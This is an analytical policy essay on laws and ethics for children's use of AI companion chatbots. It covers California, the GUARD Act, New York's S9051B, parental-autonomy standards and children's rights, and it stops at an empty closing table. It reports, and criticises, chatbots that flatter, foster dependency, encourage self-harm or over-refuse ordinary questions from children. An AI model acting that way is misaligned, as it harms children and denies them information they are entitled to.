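California's legislature passed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, in September 2025. The bill would have barred vendors from offering a child a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of behaviors such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, engaging in erotic conversation, offering therapy without professional supervision, and putting agreement with the child ahead of facts or safety.

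The word "capable" made the bill hard to comply with. A language model can produce almost any text, so no vendor could honestly promise that its chatbot would never do these things. Opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that ordinary advice about losing weight might encourage an eating disorder that the user had never mentioned. They also asked what a truthful chatbot should tell a 7-year-old about Santa. The bill covered general assistants that simulate a lasting relationship, and the surest way for their vendors to comply would have been to turn away everyone under 18.

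Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 for this reason, writing that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban". He added that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely. His first reason is good, but the second is weaker because a pupil can learn about bias and misinformation from a chatbot that doesn't pretend to be her friend. Newsom had already signed SB 243, a milder law that requires notices that the chatbot is AI, reminders to take a break and a procedure for responding to suicidal users. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which relies on risk assessments and independent audits.

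### The GUARD Act

Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. The original text might have covered nearly any chatbot with a humanlike manner. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025) contains both that text and a narrower replacement. The replacement counts a system as an AI companion only if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. The system must also show persistent affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

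A vendor would have to verify the age of every user of such a product and lock out anyone under 18, regardless of their parents' wishes. Each violation could cost up to $250,000. The bill would also create separate offences for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engages children in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill themselves.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 11 May but does not appear to have had a floor vote. In mid-November, senators were trying to attach a different online-safety bill to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the GUARD Act before its term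 ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, accepts that the new definition is better but still opposes the bill. It gives the example of a family that decides a chatbot helps an isolated teenager practise talking to people. It also expects small developers to block all younger users rather than risk the fines. Its point about the definition seems partly right, because "emotional disclosures" could describe much of what adolescents type into a general assistant, though the requirement of a simulated relationship or emotional interaction excludes some of it.

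### What Character.ai did

Character.ai restricted minors' use of its chatbots before any law required it to. On 29 October 2025, a day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit in stages. They could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company combined its own age estimates with outside checks to identify users under 18.

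Several families had sued by then. Character.ai and Google settled several of the suits in early 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. For minors, Character.ai kept the fiction but removed the ongoing conversations in which a character could answer a lonely child at any hour. Component analysis would support roughly the same distinction. The company said that fewer than a tenth of its users were under 18, so it lost less business than the headlines suggested.

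### New York's twelve prohibitions

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Assembly had passed it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The law covers much more than companion chatbots, though press reports often describe it as a companion chatbot law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that converses in writing or sound and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. This definition includes ChatGPT and generative AI toys such as talking bears.

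The act protects every user in New York unless the vendor has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't a child. A vendor therefore gains nothing by not asking, because it must give anyone whose age it hasn't checked the restricted version. That version may not have any of these features:

| Clause | Prohibited feature |
|---|---|
| a | Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or feels human emotions |
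| b | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure |
| c | Presenting output as the chatbot's personal opinion, or making emotional appeals |
| d | Flattery or sycophancy |
| e | Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response |
| f | Using health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session |
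| g | Deceiving children about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature |
| h | Any other feature simulating companionship or deceiving children that the attorney general names in regulations |
| i | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or illegal or abusive use of drugs or alcohol |
| j | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professionals and suitable adults |
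| k | Optimising engagement at the expense of the safety guardrails |
| l | Sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material |

The act exempts systems that businesses use internally. It also exempts customer-service bots and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot answer on other subjects. It doesn't mention schools or tutoring. A tutor that only teaches fractions might qualify as technical assistance, but one that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history class probably presents itself as a human character and might well break clause a. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier version for covering tutoring and accessibility tools, and the final definition does little to address that objection.

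The attorney general enforces the act and can ask a court for up to $25,000 per violation, for damages and the vendor's profits, and for an order to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The act voids any clause that waives liability, including one in a vendor's terms of service.

### Two replies to a lonely 15-year-old

A 15-year-old might tell a chatbot that nobody sat with her at lunch again, and it might answer, "I hate that they did that to you. I missed you today, and you're more interesting than all of them." This reply claims human emotions, implies a personal relationship and flatters her. The act plainly forbids it, and few people outside the companion business would object to that.

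A school counsellor might not object to a different answer: "That sounds lonely. Has it been going on for long? It took courage to write that down. I think it could help to ask someone from chess club to eat with you, or to tell a teacher you trust." Yet nearly every sentence in it carries some legal risk. She never said that she felt lonely, so the opening may go beyond a direct response to her message. Praise for her courage may count as flattery, which the act doesn't define. "I think" sounds like a personal opinion. If she mentioned the chess club last week, the chatbot is using personal information from an earlier session.

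In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, who makes this criticism more generally, saying it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A court might well accept the counsellor's version. But a vendor that sends millions of such replies, and faces penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, may prefer its chatbot to tell the girl that many students eat alone and that she could speak to a trusted adult, a reply that would probably lead her to close the app.

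The limit on memory has a more serious flaw, because the act makes no exception for safety. If she had written last week that she was thinking about suicide, the chatbot could not use that information tonight, whereas a counsellor would remember it. The attorney general could remove some of the uncertainty by publishing sample replies with her regulations, but she may not be able to add a safety exception to the act.

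### Would adolescents go somewhere worse?

Critics of bans predict that adolescents will find other products. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) calls blanket bans ineffective and warns against cutting children off from useful tools. An adolescent who loses access to a companion chatbot with filters could turn to an offshore app without them, or download a model and run it at home.

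Something similar seems to have happened with pornography. David Lang and colleagues found in 2025 that when US states began to require age checks, searches there for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for a big rival that ignored the law rose by almost as much. Adults must have made many of those searches, and wanting a friend is different from wanting pornography, but the result still makes the objection hard to dismiss.

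Whether a ban pushes children toward unfiltered apps depends on what it removes. Character.ai's younger users lost the conversations they had come for, so they had a reason to look elsewhere. New York's act lets a 15-year-old keep using ChatGPT, but without declarations of affection. Many children never wanted those, because they opened a general assistant to do their homework. Few children told Common Sense Media that they would turn to a chatbot first about personal problems, and most of the others would have little reason to look for an unfiltered app.

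*CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026) proposes protecting only children under 13, which would avoid much of the problem. But the most popular chatbots already set their minimum age at 13, and most of the adolescents whose deaths prompted these bills were older than that.

The objection is much stronger for the few adolescents who rely on a chatbot for company, and they are probably among the children a ban is most meant to protect. New York's attorney general can sue a vendor outside the state, but an anonymous developer abroad is unlikely to pay. These adolescents are also the most likely to notice if cautious vendors remove all warmth from mainstream chatbots. A rule that clearly allowed the reply about the chess club would give them less reason to leave those chatbots.

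## Leaving the decision mainly to parents

The GUARD Act would bar an isolated 15-year-old from using a companion chatbot even if his or her mother thinks it is helping. Industry groups and some policy analysts would leave the decision to the mother. They want vendors to give parents good controls and honest information, parents to set the rules for their own children, and the law to address only documented harms.

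### Why parents decide

US law already leaves most decisions about a child's medical care to parents. *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (Diekema, 2004) gives four reasons for this. Most parents care about their child and know the child better than outsiders do. They can weigh one child's interests against those of the rest of the family. They should be free to pass on their own values, and families need some freedom from intrusion to flourish. *Between Patient, Parent and Provider* (Salter, 2026) adds that parents bear the responsibility for what they decide. These reasons also apply to chatbots. A father, unlike a legislature, can find out whether his 13-year-old is up late with a chatbot because she is writing a fantasy novel or because she has stopped seeing her friends.

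These reasons leave open how parents should choose and when the state may overrule them. Salter treats these as separate questions and argues that the first needs a "guidance principle" and the second an "intervention principle". Paediatric ethicists have argued for decades about whether one standard can be used for both.

Under the traditional best-interests standard, whoever decides for a child must choose the option that does the child the most good. Diekema objects that no parent does this. He takes his own children in the car when he gets his morning coffee, which exposes them to a small risk without benefiting them, and few people would say he must stay at home. The standard also gives courts little help when people disagree about values. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, may refuse a blood transfusion for their child because they believe the child's salvation depends on refusing.

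Diekema instead proposes the harm principle, under which the state may overrule parents who refuse treatment only if their decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm compared with the other options. The harm must be imminent, and the treatment must be necessary, proven to work and clearly better for the child than what the parents chose. There must be no less intrusive option, the state must treat similar cases alike, and most parents would have to find the intervention reasonable. A transfusion that would save a child's life easily meets these conditions. But Delaware's Supreme Court let the parents of Colin Newmark, a boy with lymphoma, refuse chemotherapy that was dangerous and offered him less than a 40% chance of survival.

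The paediatrician and philosopher Lainie Friedman Ross proposes an alternative called constrained parental autonomy. Under it, parents may put the family's interests ahead of one child's, provided they meet every child's basic needs, which are roughly what a child needs to become an adult who can run their own life. Parents also must not treat the child merely as a means to someone else's ends. John Mullen (2000), reviewing Ross's book *Children, Families, and Health Care Decision Making*, complains that she lets parents and their culture define too much of what a child needs.

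All three standards come from medicine, so the chatbot examples in this table are extrapolations.

| Standard | What a parent could allow | What a parent could forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests, taken literally | A maths tutor, if no available teacher or book would serve the child better | Any chatbot that is worse for the child than the alternatives, but not a tutor she badly needs |
| Harm principle | Almost anything, including a best-friend persona for a contented 16-year-old, but not for one whose persona is encouraging him to kill himself | All chatbots, unless losing one would put the child in serious danger |
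| Constrained parental autonomy | A companion that leaves time for sleep, school and friends, but not the sale of a child's private conversations for the family's profit | All chatbots, even on religious grounds, if the child still gets an adequate education |

A ban on companion chatbots for everyone under 18 would probably fail Diekema's test. Most adolescents who use them are in no imminent danger, nobody has shown that a ban would prevent the deaths that prompted it, and parental controls are a less intrusive option that lawmakers could try first.

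Most specialists accept something like this deference to parents, at least for younger children. Seventeen scholars met in 2022 and published six joint recommendations in 2023, which Diekema and Ross signed. Rotermund, in *SLU Ethicists, Leading Scholars Publish Guidance for Parents, Physicians Making Medical Decisions*, reports that the group gives parents "wide, but not unlimited, discretion". It reserves state intervention for cases where milder measures have failed and the child faces serious imminent harm or lacks something basic. But the recommendations cover infancy to primary school, and the group left open whether they also fit teenagers, who are the main audience for companion chatbots. Some British scholars reject this threshold for intervention. Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023), in *How should we decide how to treat the child*, argue that judges should keep deciding by the child's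 best interests when parents and doctors disagree.

The medical analogy has a larger weakness. Parents in a hospital choose among treatments that a clinician has already judged acceptable, while parents in an app store have no such adviser. Under the same recommendations, the clinician's first duty is to the child's health. Diekema's test also concerns the state overruling one family's decision about one child, whereas a chatbot safety rule restricts what a company may sell. Toy safety law similarly bans lead paint but leaves parents wide discretion over which legal toys to buy.

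### The case against broad rules

Ambrose makes the fullest policy case for relying on parents. State legislatures were considering nearly 100 chatbot bills as of August 2026, and Ambrose argues that most of the popular ideas in such bills would do more harm than good because the same feature can help one child and hurt another. A tutor that celebrates an A on a test is harmless, but a companion chatbot that turns cold when its user misses a day is manipulative. Instead of banning rewards, Ambrose would have the law require controls that let parents restrict them, set time limits, filter content and adjust flattery. Parents could also mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and any app with age-restricted content would have to check for that mark.

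This approach still leaves much for the law to do. Ambrose supports rules that make vendors refer suicidal users to crisis services, and praises a Utah law that involves licensed therapists in developing mental-health chatbots. Vendors would also have to label paid content, and AI companions in roles like a teacher's or a nurse's would have to report abuse as those professionals do.

Ambrose worries that vendors may respond to broader duties to protect children from "harm" by blocking useful answers about depression, eating disorders or sexuality. The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that would give parents more control, also raises privacy concerns because it would collect logs of children's conversations, including those of adolescents who went to a chatbot because they could not ask at home. Bans would deprive children of help when no adult is available, and much of rural America is short of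 mental-health professionals. This argument against bans is stronger for a tested mental-health service than for a companion chatbot that nobody has evaluated.

The free-speech argument has a strong precedent. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly on the grounds that some parents saw no harm in the games and the state should not decide for them. Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers AI-generated text. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, to treat Character.ai's output as protected speech.

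Ambrose is least convincing on sycophancy. Ambrose argues against restricting it partly by citing a study in which users preferred flattering models even when the models gave bad advice. That preference may be a matter of taste for an adult, but a child's preference for a model that gives bad advice is a reason for someone to step in.

Business groups have made a narrower case about cost and clarity. In a letter of 14 April, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and four other trade associations opposed the bill unless it was amended. They welcomed its general approach of letting children use chatbots with protective defaults and parental controls. They objected to the March text, not the later version that became law.

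The coalition objected mainly to the definition of harm, which included severe or foreseeable psychological harm "to a reasonable child". A 7-year-old and a 17-year-old react very differently to the same reply, and the signatories doubted that any auditor could say how a hypothetical child would take it. They also warned that firms audited under European law had spent millions of dollars because few auditors were qualified. Each missed notice would count as a separate violation, and a prosecutor could seek punitive damages without showing that anyone was hurt. The coalition asked legislators to wait and learn from SB 243. Most of that law has applied since January 2026 and only its annual reporting starts in 2027, but the coalition said the law would take effect in July 2027.

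Some of these complaints are fair, especially the one about penalties. But the complaint about vagueness also applies to limiting the law to serious harm, since a court would still have to decide what counts as serious psychological harm. Diekema admits that applying his own threshold requires interpretation. The coalition also called the bill's requirements for parental controls too prescriptive and argued that outside audits generally do not make products safer. If vendors design the controls as they like and no independent party checks their claims, parents have to take the "honest information" on trust.

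Conflicting state laws cause real problems, but these are easy to exaggerate. New York prohibits a list of features and California requires risk assessments, and a vendor can usually obey both by following the stricter rule on each point. Large companies can afford the lawyers for this, but a three-person firm with a spelling tutor may leave a state instead, and pupils there would lose the tutor.

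### Do parents use the controls?

The best available figure suggests that few parents use supervision tools. Snapchat's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told senators in 2024 that 200,000 parents had linked their accounts to those of 400,000 adolescents, according to a news story that The Hill circulated. Snapchat had about 60 million daily users under 18, so the links covered fewer than 1 in 100 of them. No chatbot vendor seems to have published a comparable number, and parents may worry more about a chatbot than about a messaging app. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen's Algorithm and More* (2026) reports that the number of US adolescents under parental supervision on Instagram more than doubled in a year. Meta did not disclose the number, so the share may still be small.

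Many parents are not aware of any chatbot use to control. In Pew's survey of parents of adolescents, 18% said that their child did not use chatbots and another 28% were not sure (Pew Research Center, 2026). *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly four in ten had never talked with their adolescent about chatbots. Only 18% would accept their adolescent getting emotional support from one. Among parents with household incomes under $30,000, 43% had talked about chatbots with their adolescent, compared with 56% of better-off parents.

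The gap looks wider for younger children. In France, 40% of children aged 11 and 12 used general AI tools every week, but only 26% of their parents realised it, according to The News International's *French parents underestimate children's AI use, survey finds* (2026). In the United States, about one in ten parents said their child aged 5 to 12 had ever used a chatbot, according to The Voice's *How parents manage screen time for kids, AI chatbots*. But the Youth AI Safety Institute found that nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used one, which would put the share for ages 5 to 12 above a fifth even if no younger child had. The parents' survey is about a year older, which may explain part of the difference.

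Children can also get round controls. Ambrose opposes legal time limits partly because a child can open a second account or borrow a friend's, but children can avoid a parent's time limit in the same way. When OpenAI introduced its parental controls in September 2025, an adolescent had to accept the link to a parent's account and could later break it, though the parent would be notified. Some features can be useful. OpenAI's *Presentem el control parental*, the Catalan version of its announcement, explains that linked parents can now make Study Mode, which guides pupils through a problem, the default for every new chat. Other features may not work as parents expect. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that 450 prompts produced only two parental alerts in a test that OpenAI disputes.

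Defenders of parental choice can answer that few parents use the controls because the tools are clumsy, and that parents would be more likely to set a child's age if they had to do it only once per device. They can add that a child who borrows an account can evade the state's rules as easily as a parent's. And 42% of the French parents felt they had no support at all in guiding their children's use of AI, which is an argument for helping them. These answers are reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that most parents would use better tools.

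Parents also don't seem to want to make every decision themselves. The National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) draws on two polls of 3,055 parents in total, mostly about schools. Only 11% wanted to ban screens from the first years of school, and 78% preferred limits. But 86% wanted the law to stop technology companies harvesting children's data. The union campaigns for this position, so the wording of its questions may have encouraged these answers.

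### What a parent cannot permit

Ross defends parental authority more firmly than most, but she accepts Subpart D's rule that a parent's permission alone cannot justify a high risk that brings the child no benefit. Anderson (2006), in *Parental Consent for Pediatric Research*, explains that Ross would let parents insist on a study that might help a sick child who objects, but would restrict their power to override the child when the study offers no direct benefit. The rule would limit parents' choices about a companion chatbot only if the risk were high and the benefit absent, and a defender of parental choice will dispute both for most children. The defender can add that where both are true, the harm is serious enough for the law to act even without this rule. But a law confined to documented harms, unlike an ethics board's review, cannot apply until some children have been hurt and somebody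 has proved why.

Good information may not be enough either. Anderson cites a study of parents who had enrolled their children in leukaemia trials. About half did not understand that the treatment would be assigned at random, and they still did not understand six months later, though they had every reason to pay attention and a doctor to explain. Parents understood more when a nurse was present and when they had read the consent form, so how people present information does matter, but an app's settings page offers much less help than a nurse.

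Some children have no parent who will read that page. Ambrose acknowledges that some parents do not have their children's best interests in mind, and that older adolescents need room to explore who they are. Ross's theory assumes an intimate family, and *Constrained Parental Autonomy and the Interests of Children in Non-Intimate Families* considers children who lack one. A 14-year-old in a group home may have nobody who has the authority to link an account to hers and cares enough to do it.

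The best reply is to start every child on protective settings and let parents loosen them. Ambrose cites with approval Meta's guidelines, which bar adolescents from using its AI characters unless a parent agrees. This approach protects the girl in the group home and still lets the mother of the isolated 15-year-old decide that a companion is good for him. But if as few parents change the settings as linked their accounts on Snapchat, whoever chooses the defaults will decide for nearly all children.

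## Treating the child as a holder of rights

A vendor that sets its chatbot to block every question about sex will avoid some complaints, but a 14-year-old who asks whether her boyfriend may share an intimate photo of her will get no answer. Advocates of children's rights consider this a failure, because they hold that she has her own rights to information, expression, privacy and a say in decisions, as well as to protection. Her parents and the government have duties towards her, and neither may waive those rights.

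The strongest argument for starting from the child's rights is that protecting children often depends on respecting their other rights. A girl needs the facts to protect herself. A boy whose father hits him needs somewhere private to ask for help. A vendor that never consults children won't learn which of its warnings they ignore. Adults who think only about risk tend to miss what a child loses when a chatbot refuses to help her, because refusals rarely lead to lawsuits.

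### What the Convention promises

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) took effect in September 1990, and every UN member except the United States has ratified it. It binds governments, so vendors have duties only where national law creates them. Americans can cite it in debates but cannot enforce it. The table covers the six articles that matter most here, and its last column applies them to AI products, which the drafters could not have had in mind.

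| Article | What it provides | What it could mean for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The child's best interests are "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children | A regulator gives children's interests serious weight against the vendor's |
| 5 | Governments respect parents' right and duty to guide the child, in keeping with the child's evolving capacities | Parents choose for a young child and increasingly advise an adolescent |
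| 12 | A child who can form a view may express it on any matter affecting them, and adults give it due weight | Vendors and schools ask pupils before they adopt a tutor |
| 13 | The child may seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, subject only to limits that are lawful and necessary for listed purposes | A refusal needs a better reason than embarrassment |
| 16 | The child has protection against arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and correspondence | Neither vendor nor parent reads every chat as a matter of course |
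| 17 | The child has access to information from diverse sources, and governments encourage guidelines against injurious material | Filters stop harmful content but leave health and politics alone |

The wording of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child leaves room for dispute. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a" primary consideration, not the only one. Article 13 allows states to restrict children's access to information to protect public morals, and a conservative government could use that exception to restrict facts about contraception.

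The idea of evolving capacities connects a parent's authority to a child's independence. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), from the ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency) and other UN bodies, defines it as the process by which children gradually mature and become able to exercise their rights without adults. This doesn't happen at a set age, and a child may be ahead in one area and behind in another. A 12-year-old may be good at checking a doubtful fact but not notice that a chatbot flatters her to keep her talking.

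*General comment No. 25* (2021), from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, applies these articles to software more fully than any other document. The Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor the Convention, drew on a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries. Its comments carry authority but do not bind governments. This one came out before ChatGPT but expressly covers AI.

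The Committee says that vendors and schools should use filters only to stop harmful material, and should explain any restriction to children in language they understand. It asks governments to ban commercial profiling of children of any age, and to require companies to assess how they affect children's rights and publish the results. It also says that surveillance of children should not be routine or secret, and that online counselling services should not need a parent's consent to help a child.

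Children's rights are compatible with limits on chatbots. The Committee also writes that digital devices should not replace children's contact with other people, and that the youngest children may need extra precautions. It asks governments to ensure that nobody uses automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions. That would rule out a companion chatbot that acts hurt when its user leaves. Read literally, the request would also stop an AI maths tutor from cheering up a discouraged pupil, so a legislator would have to narrow it.

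### What UNICEF asks of vendors and governments

UNICEF published the third edition of its *Guidance on AI and children* in December 2025. It sets ten requirements for governments and companies. Several are what any regulator would ask for, such as safety, data protection, fairness, transparency and proper oversight. Others come more directly from the Convention, such as supporting children's best interests and development, including children, and preparing them for a world with AI. The new edition also covers AI companions, sexual deepfakes and child labour in the AI supply chain.

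The agency was still revising the text when *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) listed some of the planned recommendations for AI companions. Under these recommendations, vendors should train companions under supervision for safety, make them disclose that they are not human, and never design them to create emotional dependency. If a child discloses a risk of harm, the chatbot should direct the child to help. Governments should prohibit any system that harms children by manipulating them.

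Another UNICEF article, Vosloo and Aptel's *Beyond algorithms* (2025), goes further. It calls for clear age limits and for vendors to withhold doubtful features from children until the doubt is resolved. The position of UNICEF's staff on companions is therefore close to that of people who support a ban. The two groups differ more over general assistants, which UNICEF's staff want children to be able to use. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) recommends that protective settings start at their highest level. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) urges regulators to prevent harm instead of reacting to it, and adds separate recommendations for companies and a policy brief comparing six jurisdictions.

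All of this is voluntary, and much of it is general. In July 2026 UNICEF brought together 27 experts, including people from 14 companies. According to UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026), participants repeatedly said that firms may accept children's rights in principle but struggle to apply them in product decisions. They asked for checklists, case studies and clearer standards.

### Gillick competence

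English judges have more experience turning a child's rights into working rules. In 1980 the government advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, a mother of several daughters, wrote to her health authority forbidding its staff to give them contraceptive or abortion advice without her consent. The authority replied that treatment was a matter for the doctor's clinical judgement, and she sued. She won in the Court of Appeal, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed that decision by three votes to two.

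In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985), decided by the House of Lords, Lord Fraser found no statute that denied a girl the capacity to consent merely because she was under 16. He thought it "verging on the absurd" to suggest that a 15-year-old could not agree to have a broken arm set. The *Children's rights legal digest* (2021), by the English children's rights charity Article 39, summarises the principle: parental authority exists for the child's benefit and dwindles as the child's understanding grows.

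Lawyers call a child under 16 "Gillick competent" if the child fully understands a proposed treatment and can therefore consent to it. The child must understand the treatment's purpose, likely effects, risks and chances of success, as well as the alternatives, including no treatment (Hiriscau, Stingelin-Giles and colleagues, 2016, *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents*). The practitioner assesses competence separately for each decision, so a 13-year-old may be competent to consent to a filling but not to starting a drug with lasting effects.

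The Lords were stricter about contraception. Under *Gillick*, a doctor may advise a girl under 16 without her parents' knowledge if she understands the advice, will not involve them despite the doctor's encouragement, and is likely to have sex anyway, and if the advice is in her best interests and her health would be at risk without it. In *Axon* (2006), the High Court of England and Wales rejected another mother's challenge to later guidance on confidential advice. But the judge added that "in the overwhelming majority of cases" parents are the best judges of a young person's welfare.

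In England, a competent child who can accept treatment does not have an equal right to refuse it. In 1990 a judge authorised blood transfusions for a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia who did not want them. The boy refused further transfusions once he turned 18, and died. In 1992 the Court of Appeal let doctors move a 16-year-old with anorexia to a specialist unit against her wishes, and held that a court may override even a competent adolescent's refusal. The Court of Appeal confirmed that power in 2021. Hiriscau and colleagues overstate the law in England when they write that British patients over 16 may refuse treatment without their parents' involvement.

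Gillick doesn't apply neatly to chatbots. A doctor meets the girl, can ask who the boyfriend is, and may lose their licence for a bad decision, while a chatbot may not know whether she is 12 or 17. But the ruling is about treatment, and reading about a treatment requires much less competence, which is why nobody tests a 14-year-old before she opens a biology book.

### From rights to rules

A standard built on these ideas would give children more independence as they grow. The parents of a 7-year-old would choose the product and could see everything. A 13-year-old could start conversations alone with protective settings on, and by 16 could change most of those settings, except the ones that guard against serious harm. Neither the Convention nor Gillick sets these ages, and research on what children understand may well change them.

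UN bodies disagree about who should consent to the use of a child's data. The Committee's earlier position would accept informed consent from either the child or a parent, depending on the child's age and capacity. Under the 2025 joint statement, which the Committee also signed, companies should obtain consent from parents or other caregivers before collecting any child's data. A chatbot can hardly work without processing what the user types, so under this rule a 17-year-old would need a parent's agreement to ask it anything. The Committee's earlier position fits children's evolving capacities better.

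Vendors would also consult children before release, rather than only measuring how long they use the product. A company could pay a varied panel of adolescents to try its refusals and warnings, then publish what it changed. Participants in UNICEF's workshop worried about how to do this safely, and some wondered whether caregivers or synthetic data could replace children. Synthetic data might help a vendor find dangerous replies, but Article 12 concerns the opinions of actual children.

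When a chatbot refuses to answer a child's question, its vendor should be able to name the harm an answer would do. Questions about puberty, a parent's affair or doubts about God may make adults uncomfortable without putting the child in danger. The chatbot should refuse to answer some questions, such as how to hide an eating disorder, but it should then explain why it won't help and tell the child where to get help.

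Children should also have more privacy as they mature. The Committee wants parents' monitoring to be proportionate and to fit the child's evolving capacities, and it warns that careless monitoring can keep a child from reaching a helpline. A mother might read her 8-year-old's chats but see only how much time her 15-year-old spends, and both children should know what she can see. There would still be an exception for serious danger, and evidence on how confidentiality affects what adolescents disclose should help define it. The vendor is a separate threat to the child's privacy, and it should not gain more access when parents lose it.

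### A 16-year-old asks about contraception

Suppose a 16-year-old asks a general assistant which contraceptive works best and whether she can get it without her mother knowing. Under a rights-based standard, the chatbot compares the methods and how often each fails in ordinary use. It explains how to see a doctor or nurse in confidence where she lives, and asks whether anyone is pressuring her. It suggests talking to a parent if that would be safe, much as Lord Fraser wanted doctors to do, but the vendor does not alert her parents or show her related adverts. In England, a 1969 statute lets her consent to medical treatment at 16, so a vendor that required her mother's permission to give her this information would be stricter than the clinic that prescribes the pill.

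Under strict parental control, the girl's mother may have blocked the subject, so that the chatbot tells the girl to ask at home, or the chatbot may answer and her mother reads the transcript that evening. Such control has serious arguments behind it. The mother may have information the chatbot lacks, such as that the boyfriend is 24. She may also have religious convictions about sex that she is entitled to teach.

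The difficulty is that some girls will not ask at home. The 1980 guidance warned that without confidentiality some young people might not seek advice at all, particularly those with parents who were "unconcerned, entirely unresponsive, or grossly disturbed". A girl in that position may have sex anyway and know less about it. Even Ambrose, who defends parental choice, shares part of this concern. For a 16-year-old the rights-based answer seems clearly better, because her mother can still argue, advise and set rules about going out, and loses only her control over what her daughter can read. If an 11-year-old asked the same question, it might be a sign of abuse, and the case for involving a responsible adult would be much stronger.

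### When rights collide

Critics object that a list of rights does not establish which right takes priority when two conflict. If a boy tells a chatbot in confidence that he has stopped eating, respecting his privacy would mean keeping his secret, but protecting his health might require telling an adult. The joint statement says governments should follow "due process" to determine the child's best interests. That procedure is for officials and does not help a vendor whose chatbot has to reply within seconds.

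The Convention narrows the choice of rules, although the objection is right that two honest vendors could read the same articles and write opposite ones. Any interference with the boy's privacy must serve a legitimate purpose and go no further than necessary, so a vendor might tell a parent that he needs help without handing over months of chats. In Gillick, the judgesResolved a conflict between a mother's authority and a girl's confidentiality by giving doctors conditions they could apply immediately. A regulator could settle such conflicts in advance for chatbots too, and until one does, rights language will leave vendors too much discretion. The other approaches need the same work, since terms like "minimal risk" and "serious harm" also have to be interpreted.

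### Access as a cover

A vendor that wants to keep adolescents on a companion app can claim to be defending their access to information. Participants in UNICEF's workshop, many of them from industry, observed that bans may neglect access and participation. They have a point, but some of them also have a commercial interest.

One way to test such a claim is to ask what the child would lose if the feature were removed. A girl who can no longer ask about contraception loses access to information. If a chatbot stops telling her that it missed her, she loses no information, though the vendor loses a way to hold her attention. Romantic fiction is a harder case because writing it is a form of expression. *Children are not test subjects*, in which the children's digital-rights group 5Rights Foundation summarizes a joint statement, states that profit can never come at the expense of children's rights.

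Evidence that restriction harms children is also weaker than advocates of access suggest. UNICEF surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of ten countries and found that those whose parents restricted their online activities were less likely to have used AI. UNICEF describes this as a negative outcome of over-restriction, but those parents were aiming for less use, and the survey doesn't show that their children were worse off. Companies could supply better evidence by carrying out impact assessments, but Firmino found that none of the companion apps she reviewed disclosed having done one. A vendor's appeal to children's rights therefore deserves little trust until an outsider can check it.

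### Where the four views part

Someone who accepts the whole Convention may still favour a ban on companion chatbots, and a defender of parental choice may want strict privacy rules. The four views overlap a good deal, but their supporters disagree on seven questions.

| Question | Where the views part |
|---|---|
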